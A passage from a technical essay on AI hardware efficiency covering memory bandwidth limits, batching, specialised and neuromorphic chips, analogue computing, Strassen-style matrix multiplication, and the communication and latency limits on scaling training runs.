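An Nvidia test chip suggests that part of this gain is achievable. Dally reports that the chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about a fiftieth of the estimated limit and four times the H100's efficiency after adjusting for precision. However, the chip is tiny, and it reached this efficiency at low voltage with half of its input values set to zero.

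The limit applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from arithmetic, and lose the energy of each switch as heat. Reversible circuits, which would recover some of that energy, and some designs that compute inside the memory could in principle exceed the limit.

Electricity is a small part of the cost today. Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price at the time. But however cheap chips become, computation will still cost at least as much as the electricity it uses. At the estimated limit of energy efficiency and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10^22 16-bit FLOPs. A run of 10^26 FLOPs would then use roughly $10,000 of electricity. A run of 10^35 FLOPs, the midpoint of Barnett and Besiroglu's direct approach, would use about $10 trillion,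 or $600 billion with 4-bit numbers.

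## Why moving data often costs more than arithmetic

Most accelerators keep a model's weights in memory outside the arithmetic units. When a language model writes text, fetching a weight usually takes far longer than multiplying by it. The chip's owner also pays for the time the arithmetic units spend waiting, so cheap arithmetic saves money only if the data reaches them on time.

### The roofline rule

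The arithmetic intensity of a program is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move per second. The roofline rule combines them into an upper limit on speed:

speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and bandwidth × arithmetic intensity

With 8-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, and it reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. A program must therefore do about 591 operations for each byte it reads from that memory to reach the peak. A program that does 59 operations per byte can run at only a tenth of the peak.

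Large matrix multiplications have high intensity because they use each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations. With 8-bit numbers, the chip moves about 3n² bytes, since it reads two matrices and writes one. The intensity is 2n/3, so an H100 needs matrices with nearly 900 rows to keep its arithmetic units busy. With 100 rows, it can reach at most 11% of its peak.

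With each generation of chips, programs need a higher intensity (more arithmetic per byte of data moved), because arithmetic has sped up faster than memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. At those rates, the required intensity almost quadruples in ten years. Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall.

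### One user and many users

Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of Meta's 405B model, has 70 billion weights. At 8 bits each they take up 70 gigabytes, which fits in an H100's 80. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight once and do two operations with it:

reading: 70 × 10^9 bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second) = 21 milliseconds

arithmetic: 140 × 10^9 FLOPs ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s) = 0.07 milliseconds

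The chip does only 2 operations for each byte it reads from memory, so reading the data takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. As a result, the chip achieves 0.3% of its peak speed.

Serving several users at once, which engineers call batching, raises the intensity. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. Counting only the weights, the roofline rule gives:

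| Users at once | FLOPs per byte | Utilisation | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.3% | 48 | 48 |
| 32 | 64 | 11% | 48 | 1,530 |
| 295 | 590 | 100% | 48 | 14,100 |
| 590 | 1,180 | 100% | 24 | 14,100 |

Adding users causes almost no slowdown until there are 295 of them. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy and each new user slows down the others.

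In practice, one H100 cannot serve 295 users with this model because it runs out of memory. The model stores intermediate results for each earlier token, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Llama 3.1 70B stores about 164,000 numbers per token. At 8 bits per number, a conversation of 2,000 tokens takes 0.33 gigabytes, so the 10 gigabytes left on the chip fit only 30 such conversations. The chip also has to read each user's cache separately, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache it reads per user. With 30 users, utilisation is about 9%.

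Eight H100s that share one copy of the weights have 570 gigabytes of memory left, enough for about 1,740 conversations, which is 58 times as many as one chip can hold. If communication between the chips took no time, utilisation would rise to about 64%. But if each conversation were 100,000 tokens long, the eight chips could hold only 34 of them, and utilisation would be below 4%.

Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 routed experts, so each expert receives one token in 32 on average. For each expert to process 295 tokens at a time, the system would have to serve more than 9,000 users at once.

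When a model reads a user's prompt, it can process all the tokens together and use each weight for thousands of them. Arithmetic speed usually limits this stage, called prefill, while memory bandwidth limits the writing stage, called decode. Some operators run the two stages on separate chips.

Real systems show the same trade-off between total output and speed for each user, so a buyer who sees only the total learns little about how responsive a system will be. In November 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published results for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest system of 72 linked chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of those results. With 5 requests at once, the system generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 per second but only 32 for each user, and one user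 in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

### Measuring chips by the work they deliver

If two chips have the same peak FLOP/s but different memory, one may serve many times as many users as the other. Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, proposed a measure for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index covers agents, which are models that work through tasks in many steps and build up long sessions. It models how much of the same workload each chip could handle and expresses the result as a multiple of Nvidia's GB300.

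On this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast and its memory is 3.6 times as large and 2.4 times as fast. No single improvement explains the result. Much of the gain probably comes from the effect in the Llama example, where extra memory allows a larger batch, which makes better use of every chip. Group size also matters, since GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip on this index of B300s in groups of eight, and both use the same type of processor.

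In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li then combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Li estimated that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The average unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore handle about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. A forecast of how many AI workers the world's chips could run would have missed this gain if it counted only FLOP/s.

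These figures are modelled and depend on the workload. For work limited by arithmetic, such as processing long prompts, the GB300's advantage over the H100 should be much closer to 2.5 times than to 25 times.

Direct tests nevertheless support a gap of this size for agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many agents a system can run at once without falling below set speeds. In the first results, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 supported 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory. Per megawatt, the GB300 supported about 24 times as many agents as the H200.

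The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a similar test, AgentX, with sessions of up to a million tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the system had already processed over 95% of the text in these sessions. The system can reuse the results if it has kept them in memory, but otherwise it must calculate them again.

Chip makers also run these tests themselves and choose which results to advertise. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 when each user gets 160 tokens per second. The ratio becomes very large at speeds the older system can barely reach, because it can serve only a few users at those speeds. At lower speeds the ratio is probably smaller.

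### More and faster memory

The most common remedy is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A GPU with more memory still runs the same programs. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes, compared with 180 on Nvidia's B200. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports AMD's claim that the MI455X produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The tests follow MLCommons's rules, but AMD made the comparison.

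Operators can also add slower, cheaper storage. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on a server with eight B300s for eight hours. When the server kept old KV caches only in HBM, 60% of its prefill work repeated calculations from earlier in the session. With a shared store of flash drives, it generated 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. Nexithon Technologies reports these figures, which come from companies that sell such storage. They still show how a system can waste operations recalculating results it didn't keep, and those operations would count as useful work in a tally of FLOPs.

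### Weights in on-chip memory

The American chip companies Groq and Cerebras keep the weights in SRAM, a type of memory on the processor. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per byte. Cerebras makes room for it by building one chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. Groq links hundreds of ordinary-sized chips. Its compiler schedules every movement of data in advance, so each chip needs less control circuitry.

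In April 2026 Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, compared eight platforms. The first three columns of figures below are makers' specifications from their study, and the last two follow from them:

| Chip | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Memory for weights, gigabytes | Bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | FLOPs per byte needed for peak speed | Chips needed to hold 70 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
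| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 591 | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,614 | 192 | 5.3 | 493 | 1 |
| Google TPU v5e | 197 | 16 | 0.82 | 241 | 5 |
| Groq | 188 | 0.23 | 80 | 2.4 | 305 |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 125,000 | 44 | 21,000 | 6 | 2 |

The fifth column is only a rough guide, because the peak speeds are not all for the same number format, but the differences are still very large. By the roofline rule, at 2 operations per byte with a single user, Groq's chip could reach at most 85% of its peak, the Cerebras chip 34% and the H100 0.3%.

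The drawback of Groq's design is the time its chips spend communicating. Together, 305 of them could read all of Llama 3.1 70B's weights in about 3 microseconds. If each of the model's 80 layers then needed a one-microsecond exchange between chips, the exchanges would take 80 microseconds, almost thirty times as long as the reading. Golden and colleagues modelled performance on the same Llama model and found that Groq was among the best platforms for generating tokens when they ignored communication, but not when they included it.

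They also measured how long each system took per token with few users and a model of only 8 billion parameters. Cerebras took 23% as long as an H100, and Groq took 30%. They tested the Cerebras chip directly but had to test Groq through the company's online service. Most of the advantage came from the hardware, since switching off the best software optimisations slowed the H100 by a factor of 2.14 at most.

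Cerebras keeps its advantage only while the batch is small. In the study's model of Llama 3.1 70B with long texts, the H100, MI300X and TPU became better choices as the number of users grew. With large batches, GPUs read each weight once for many users and no longer need such fast memory. SRAM-based chips are therefore most useful when users will pay for fast answers.

The Cerebras chip drew 80% of its rated power when idle, compared with 20% for the GPUs, and had to be busy at least 34% of the time to match the energy per token of a cluster of 32 H100s. But sending data across the wafer used tens of thousands of times less energy per byte than sending it between H100s, according to the study. The exact ratio is doubtful because the printed formula for energy divides power by time instead of multiplying them.

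Both chips are also harder to program. Groq's chip supports a few hundred of the more than 3,000 operations in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, and preparing a model for the chip can take over an hour. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half to get a Llama model running on nine racks, with help from Groq's engineers, and they could not run variants of the model. Even so, Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that Nvidia absorbed Groq's chip business in a $20 billion deal and that Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI.

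### Chips for one architecture or one model

A designer can gain more by building a chip that runs only one kind of network. In 2024 the startup Etched announced Sohu, which runs only transformers. It leaves out circuits that other networks would need and uses the space for arithmetic, but it still keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Etched claimed that eight Sohu chips could process 500,000 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, against 23,000 for eight H100s. At 140 billion FLOPs per token, that requires 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 4.4 times the 8-bit peak of eight H100s. The rest of the claimed 22-fold speedup, a factor of five, would have to come from higher utilisation, since the H100s run at only a fifth of their peak when processing 23,000 tokens per second. Higher utilisation is plausible for large batches with short conversations, but the extra arithmetic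 would do little for one user or for long agent sessions, where HBM is the limit. These are Etched's own figures, and Golden and colleagues did not test the chip.

The main risk for Etched is a change in model architecture. Transformers replaced LSTMs within a few years, and a chip that could run only LSTMs would have lost most of its value. Future models may keep the transformer's basic form but replace its attention step, and whether Sohu could run them would depend on the details.

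Taalas, a startup in Toronto, goes further and builds the weights of one model into the chip's wiring, so the chip never has to fetch them. The first version, from early 2026, contains Llama 3.1 8B, and Taalas says it writes about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The blog post *Inference Blindness* credits a 24-person team in Toronto with a chip that is 100 times faster, but the gain depends on which chip it is compared with. By the roofline rule, an H100 running that model at 8 bits could write at most about 420 tokens per second for one user, and Taalas's figure is about 40 times that limit. The advantage over a chip with SRAM would be smaller.

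The owner of such a chip cannot switch to a better model without buying new hardware, though Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months. Large models also have to be split across many linked chips. At 8 billion parameters per chip, DeepSeek-V3 would need 84. Taalas also shortened many of the weights to 3 bits and acknowledges some loss of quality. The speed figures are the company's own, and Golden and colleagues did not test this chip either.

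A fixed chip makes the most sense for a small model that will do the same job for years. It is a poor choice for developers trying to build the first human-level system, because they constantly change their models.

### Why training chips must exchange results

Training uses each weight for thousands of tokens at a time, so its arithmetic intensity is high. Its difficulty is the amount of work. One H100 running at 40% of its 8-bit peak would take about 4,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOPs. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, in four main ways:

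- In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups add up the changes they have calculated for each weight.
- In tensor parallelism, each chip holds part of every table of weights. Its totals are incomplete until it combines them with those of other chips.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass their results along.
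- In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts, and tokens travel to the chips that hold theirs.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how much traffic this creates. Adding up one number across N chips and giving every chip the total takes at least 2(N − 1) messages, or about two per chip. Data parallelism requires this for every weight, so each copy of DeepSeek-V3 would receive about 1.3 trillion numbers per training step.

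Pipelines can also leave chips idle. If ten groups of chips hold successive layers and process a batch in ten pieces, the last group waits nine steps before it can start, and each group is idle 47% of the time. With 90 pieces, idle time falls to 9%, but the matrices in each piece are smaller, which lowers the arithmetic intensity. Newer schedules can remove the idle time completely, but they still require many pieces.

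A larger batch would give each chip more work. Training uses the text in a batch to estimate how the weights should change, but beyond a certain batch size, more text hardly improves the estimate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, based on scaling laws, that the largest useful batch grows as training compute to the power 1/6. A run with ten times the compute could then use a batch only about 1.5 times as large, but would need ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. As runs grow, each chip does less work per step, until moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

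### How large a run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, for a three-month training run with 2024 technology, utilisation starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOPs. Faster links between servers, which were already on sale, could raise that threshold to about 10^30 FLOPs. Above about 10^31 FLOPs, the run could not finish in three months with any number of chips.

The last limit comes from latency, the minimum time that each operation takes however little data it involves. They assume a model with 100 blocks of layers. In each training step, the model has to do 400 matrix multiplications one after another, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months have room for 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.8 × 10^15 tokens. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, it would have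 4.4 × 10^14 parameters, so its training would take

6 × (4.4 × 10^14) × (8.8 × 10^15) ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOPs.

More chips would not help, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

The size of training run at which utilisation starts to fall depends heavily on the network. It is 10^27 FLOPs for servers with eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and 3 × 10^28 FLOPs for servers with eight A100s. The A100 servers do arithmetic only 2.5 times as fast, but their links to other servers are four times as fast, which largely explains the difference. Peak FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to hardware for very large training runs too.

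All these thresholds could be off by a factor of ten to a hundred, because small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The largest feasible run grows with the square of the batch size and of the training time, so doubling either would quadruple it. Cutting latency to a tenth would allow runs 100 times as large, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that better links could achieve more. Further gains would have to come from methods that work with much larger batches, or from models with fewer and wider layers. Under optimistic but speculative assumptions, the point where utilisation starts to fall could be 1,000 times higher.

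Grok 4, the largest known training run, used 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from there, they would reach 10^28 around the middle of 2027 and 10^31 in late 2031. The calculation applies to pretraining. Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out, because many copies of a model can attempt different tasks separately before the developer combines the results.

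The limits matter most for the highest estimates of what human-level AI needs. Cotra's median for a brain-sized model with a medium horizon is 3 × 10^34 FLOPs, over a thousand times the latency limit for a three-month run. With the same batch size, number of layers and latency, a run of that size would take at least nine years, even if the chips and electricity were free. A run at the midpoint of Barnett and Besiroglu's direct approach, 10^35 FLOPs, would take over sixteen years.

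## Hardware that could reduce the number of operations

A chip reduces the number of operations only if it makes practical a method that needs fewer of them but runs too slowly on an ordinary accelerator, such as a GPU, to keep most of that advantage. Better memory and faster links let a chip finish the same operations sooner, and shorter numbers reduce the time and energy each operation takes. Mixture-of-experts saves operations on any GPU, so it doesn't depend on specialised hardware. The new method also has to produce a system as capable as before, because training a smaller, weaker model would save operations too.

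### Skipping zeros

Multiplying a number by zero and adding the result to a sum leaves the sum unchanged, so a chip that can locate the zeros in advance can skip both operations. Developers can set unimportant weights to zero after training (pruning), and those weights stay zero for every token. Zeros also occur in the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, but their positions change with every token.

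Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's chips have supported one pattern of zero weights, in which at least two of every four weights are zero. The chip stores the other two and a short code for their positions, which it uses to pick out the matching inputs. This halves the multiplications and doubles the peak speed. Researchers have pruned finished models with about 175 billion parameters to this pattern with only a small increase in loss. But the saving cannot exceed a factor of two, and pruning is only worthwhile if the pruned model performs better than a dense model with half as many weights, which would save as much computation on any chip.

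Pruning weights or activations without a fixed pattern usually does less damage, because developers can remove whichever ones matter least. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), Richter, Lin and colleagues put a gate in front of each table of weights that sets an activation to zero if it lies between −Δ and Δ. The model learns a separate Δ for each table, and a penalty during training pushes more activations towards zero. This removed up to 76% of the multiply-adds with little loss of performance. Earlier methods had removed over 90% in some layers, but far less across the whole model.

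A chip that skipped all those zeros with no overhead would run about four times as fast. GPUs gain much less, as Richter and colleagues explain. A GPU's arithmetic units work in lockstep, so a unit with a zero usually has to wait for its neighbours to finish. GPU memory is also fastest when the chip reads long unbroken stretches, and scattered zeros break them up.

Skipping zeros saves less memory traffic when a chip serves many users at once. If 76% of the activations are zero for a single user, the chip has to read only 24% of the weights. With eight users whose zeros fall in different places, it has to read the 89% of weights that at least one of them needs, and with 32 users it has to read nearly all of them. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of these difficulties because they skip weights in blocks of millions, and the arithmetic within each block they use is still dense.

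### Replacing multiplications with additions

If every weight is −1, 0 or 1, a network hardly needs to multiply. For each weight, it adds the input, subtracts it or skips it, then rescales the total. The best-known networks of this kind are Microsoft's BitNet models. Each weight holds log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information.

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model with 370 million parameters that uses such weights, about 35% are zero. A chip that skips those and does one addition for each of the others needs about 0.65 operations per weight instead of the usual 2.

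A GPU doesn't get this saving, because its matrix circuits multiply even when the weight is 1. It saves only memory, since the weights take up about a tenth of the space of 16-bit ones. To avoid the multiplications as well, a chip would need adders in place of most of its multipliers.

Training would benefit less than inference. Of the 6 operations per weight per token, the 4 that multiply by the weights could shrink to 1.3. The other 2 would remain because they multiply activations by error signals, and neither is limited to −1, 0 and 1. The total would therefore drop to about 3.3 at best. As with other short formats, developers would have to keep a copy of each weight in a longer format during training.

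It is unclear how much less capable such models are than comparable transformers. Abreu and colleagues report average scores on six multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would give about 33%. The model with 370 million parameters scored 39.6%, and a comparable transformer scored 41.1%. The first model also replaces attention with a simpler step, so the comparison mixes the effects of two changes. A somewhat larger transformer from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 51.1%, and Abreu and colleagues attribute its higher score mainly to better training.

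The BitNet model that Microsoft released in 2025 has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, its training took about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs, a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total, so it is weak evidence of whether the method would work in a frontier model.

### Chips that compute only when a signal arrives

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by leaving most connections idle most of the time. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 small cores, each of which stores its own weights next to its arithmetic circuits. A core sends a message only when it has a nonzero value to pass on, and the receiving cores do only the calculations for that message. Irregularly placed zeros are not a problem, because the cores don't have to process each value in step with their neighbours. SpiNNaker 2, from Dresden and Manchester, works in a similar way, with about 150 small general-purpose processors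 on each chip. Researchers have run a small recurrent language model on it.

Abreu and colleagues adapted the model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2 and compared it with models of similar size on GPUs, serving one user at a time. One of the GPUs was Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small module for robots and cameras. These are the results for texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Model and chip | Writing, tokens per second | Writing, joules per token | Reading, tokens per second | Reading, millijoules per token |
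|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without multiplication, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 0.4 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| The same model, H100 | 13.5 | 9.8 | 84,600 | 0.9 |
| Transformer, H100 | 20.9 | 8.2 | 60,500 | 3.8 |
| Transformer, Jetson Orin Nano | 12.8 | 1.2 | 1,440 | 11.5 |

Loihi 2 looks much better than the H100 at generating text, but the H100's speed of 13.5 tokens per second is strangely low. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.74 gigabytes, which an H100 can read about 4,500 times a second, so the chip spent almost all its time on something other than reading weights or arithmetic, most likely software overhead. When processing a long input, where it could handle many tokens together, the H100 was 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 and used a quarter of the energy. The Loihi 2 figures are also estimates from a preliminary version, for which Abreu and colleagues built one of the model's 24 blocks on a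 single chip.

That version didn't yet make use of zero activations. Richter and colleagues calculate that their gates would make the same kind of model up to 5.4 times as fast at writing text on Loihi 2 and 3.5 times as fast at reading it. They project up to 37 times the speed of a transformer on a small GPU. They got these figures by putting the share of zeros into a formula for the chip's speed, and did not run the sparse model on the chip.

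Larger spiking models exist only in software. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) converted trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters into spiking form. Their method rounds each activation to a small whole number and sends that many spikes, so the receiving side adds the weight once per spike instead of multiplying. They report task scores similar to those of the best 4-bit versions and up to 13 times less energy use, and they offer the design as a guide for future chips.

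Using spikes doesn't necessarily reduce the number of operations by much. If an activation can be as high as 7, sending it takes seven time steps. If a neuron fires in 20% of those steps, each weight takes part in 1.4 additions on average, compared with one multiplication and one addition in the ordinary network. Most of the benefit would come from additions being simpler to compute than multiplications. At a firing rate of 10%, which Xu and colleagues also mention, each weight would take part in 0.7 additions.

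Capacity is the main obstacle to anything larger. A Loihi 2 chip holds at most 120 million synapses, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Storing DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights would take at least 5,600 chips, nearly five times as many as the 1,152 in Intel's largest system, Hala Point. China's Darwin Monkey has 100 billion synapses on 960 chips, a thousandth of the lower estimate for the brain, and draws about 2,000 watts, a hundred times the brain's power.

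Developers also trained all of these language models on ordinary processors. Event-driven chips might therefore lower the computing speed needed to run a human-level system, but so far they have not reduced the FLOPs needed to train one.

### Letting electric currents do the sum

Analogue in-memory computing multiplies matrices without digital arithmetic. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through the cell. To multiply an input by that weight, the chip applies a voltage proportional to the input. By Ohm's law, the current through the cell is the voltage times the conductance. All the cells in a column feed the same wire, where their currents add up. The chip therefore multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights in one step, without moving the weights.

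Strictly speaking, an analogue chip performs no FLOPs, but counting its work as zero would make any comparison with a digital chip meaningless. If it runs a network that would take 10^12 FLOPs on a GPU, it is sensible to say that it does the work of 10^12 FLOPs more efficiently. The same difficulty arises with the brain, which does no floating-point arithmetic either.

Whether an analogue array uses much less energy depends on the converters. The rest of the system is digital, so the chip has to turn each input into a voltage and measure each output current. An array of 256 × 256 cells does 65,536 multiply-adds with 256 input conversions and 256 output conversions. Larger arrays do more multiply-adds per conversion, but the range of possible sums also grows, and each extra bit of precision makes a converter use roughly two to four times the energy.

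The cells are also imprecise. Their conductance differs slightly from what the engineers intended, drifts over time and fluctuates with each reading. Averaging repeated readings can reduce the random part of the error, but halving it takes four readings, which cancels much of the saving. Neural networks tolerate some noise, especially if developers add similar noise during training. Training on the analogue chip itself is harder, because it requires millions of tiny, accurate changes to cells that are difficult to set even once.

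In 2023 IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five analogue chips. The share of words it got wrong rose from 7.5% to 9.3%. The chips performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times the peak of an H100 using 8-bit numbers. But digital chips are still improving, and a small Nvidia test chip has reached 95.6 trillion operations per joule with 4-bit numbers. For language models, the evidence comes mostly from simulation. In 2025 IBM researchers trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters to withstand simulated analogue noise, and its scores stayed close to those of a digital version with 4-bit weights.

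### Multiplying matrices in fewer steps

All the methods so far change the network or the way the chip represents it. Fast matrix multiplication leaves the network unchanged and computes the same product with fewer multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes at least eight multiplications, but eventually found that seven are enough.

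The small layer from the section on accelerators shows how it works. Its inputs were (1, 2) and (3, 4), its weights were 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row, and its outputs were (19, 22) and (43, 50). Strassen's method first adds and subtracts some of the numbers, then multiplies seven pairs:

- P1 = (1 + 4) × (5 + 8) = 65
- P2 = (3 + 4) × 5 = 35
- P3 = 1 × (6 − 8) = −2
- P4 = 4 × (7 − 5) = 8
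- P5 = (1 + 2) × 8 = 24
- P6 = (3 − 1) × (5 + 6) = 22
- P7 = (2 − 4) × (7 + 8) = −30

The four outputs are sums of these products:

P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 = 19

P3 + P5 = 22

P2 + P4 = 43

P1 − P2 + P3 + P6 = 50

For single numbers this is a bad bargain, because it saves one multiplication and raises the additions from 4 to 18. But each of the eight numbers can also stand for a block of a larger matrix. Multiplying two blocks then takes far more work than adding them. For matrices with n rows and columns, the operation counts are

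ordinary method: 2n³ − n²

Strassen's method, applied once: 1.75n³ + 2.75n²

Strassen's method needs fewer operations than standard multiplication for matrices with 16 or more rows, and for large matrices it saves an eighth. Applying it again to the blocks reduces the number of block products from 64 to 49, a saving of 23%.

On real chips the matrices have to be much larger, because the extra sums create more data to move. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (Pogue and Nicolici, 2025) cites earlier CPU and GPU programs whose break-even sizes ranged from about 900 to 20,000 rows.

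Newer software does better. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of this type on 960 matrix sizes taken from two language models and a video model. The gains over the best standard software were about 7.5% on Nvidia's H20, 12% on an A100 with 32-bit numbers and up to 18% on CPUs. The program uses the ordinary method whenever memory is the limit, so it gains nothing when a model generates text for only a few users.

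The choice of chips made it easier for Strassen's method to save time. The H20 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with about a seventh of its arithmetic speed and slightly faster memory. By Zhu and colleagues' rule, one round of Strassen's method saves time on an H20 for square matrices with more than about 1,900 rows, compared with about 15,000 on an H100. The weight matrices in DeepSeek-V3's experts are 7,168 by 2,048, which is too small for the method to save time on an H100, however many tokens it processes at once. The faster a chip's arithmetic is relative to its memory, the less it gains from doing less arithmetic but moving more data.

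Rounding is another obstacle. In a language model, the rows of the input matrix are tokens, so Strassen's method adds different tokens together and relies on the unwanted parts cancelling later. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, rounding keeps them from cancelling exactly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied two rounds of the method to a 14-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 35% to 19%.

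Better rounding restored the accuracy, but text that should have had no effect still changed the model's answers. When two requests shared a batch, replacing the text of one changed the answer to the other in about 40 to 50% of cases. The outputs also revealed which of 32 candidate texts the other request contained. Xie and colleagues solved this by using whole numbers, which cancel exactly. Their version gives exactly the same result as ordinary 8-bit whole-number arithmetic, with 49 block products instead of 64. It made a complete serving system only 1.2 to 5.6% faster.

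A chip built for Strassen's method could keep more of the saving. Pogue and Nicolici designed one with seven small systolic arrays instead of the usual eight. Extra adders combine the blocks as they stream in, so the sums take no extra time and aren't written to memory. One round of the method reduces the number of multipliers needed by a factor of 1.14, and two rounds reduce it by a factor of 1.31. The design works for matrices as small as 32×32 and 24×24. Of all the methods here, this comes closest to hardware that performs the same computation with fewer operations.

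The design was tested on a reconfigurable chip, whose multipliers have a fixed width. A custom chip for 8-bit numbers would need 9-bit multipliers, because Strassen's method adds numbers before multiplying them, and the sum of two 8-bit numbers can need 9 bits. If a multiplier's energy use grows with the square of its width, a 9-bit multiplier uses 27% more energy than an 8-bit one, which outweighs the saving from doing an eighth fewer multiplications. At 16 bits, the two effects roughly balance. The move to shorter numbers has therefore made Strassen's method less useful for AI chips.

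Mathematicians have long looked for methods that save more operations than Strassen's. The work grows with n to some power, called the exponent. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3 and Strassen's about 2.81, and by 2024 the best known was about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that the exponent can come down to 9/4, or 2.25, but did not construct a method that achieves it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

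The proof also shows that multiplying two matrices with n rows takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications, not counting additions. For 4,096 rows, that minimum is 67 million, while the ordinary method uses 69 billion. The proof therefore leaves room, in principle, for up to a thousandfold reduction in multiplications at sizes that AI chips handle every day.

No known method comes close to that limit at such sizes. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to 9/4, but calls it "galactic" because its fixed overhead is so large that it would save operations only for matrices far larger than any computer could store. Maier likewise expects no change in practical computing. The limit applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. A neural network can tolerate approximate answers, and its matrices can contain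 many zeros, so the theorem doesn't bound what other methods might save.

### The hardware lottery

None of these methods has yet cut the operations in a large training run. They may not work well enough, or nobody may have had the hardware to test them fairly. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure and disappear for years. Researchers knew how to train neural networks in the 1980s, for example, but the networks took over image recognition only after researchers trained AlexNet on GPUs in 2012.

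Hooker warned that specialised chips would make it more expensive to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to generative AI, where chips designed around transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. In a small example of the same problem, Abreu and colleagues found that the model that needs no matrix multiplication wrote more slowly than the transformer on an H100.

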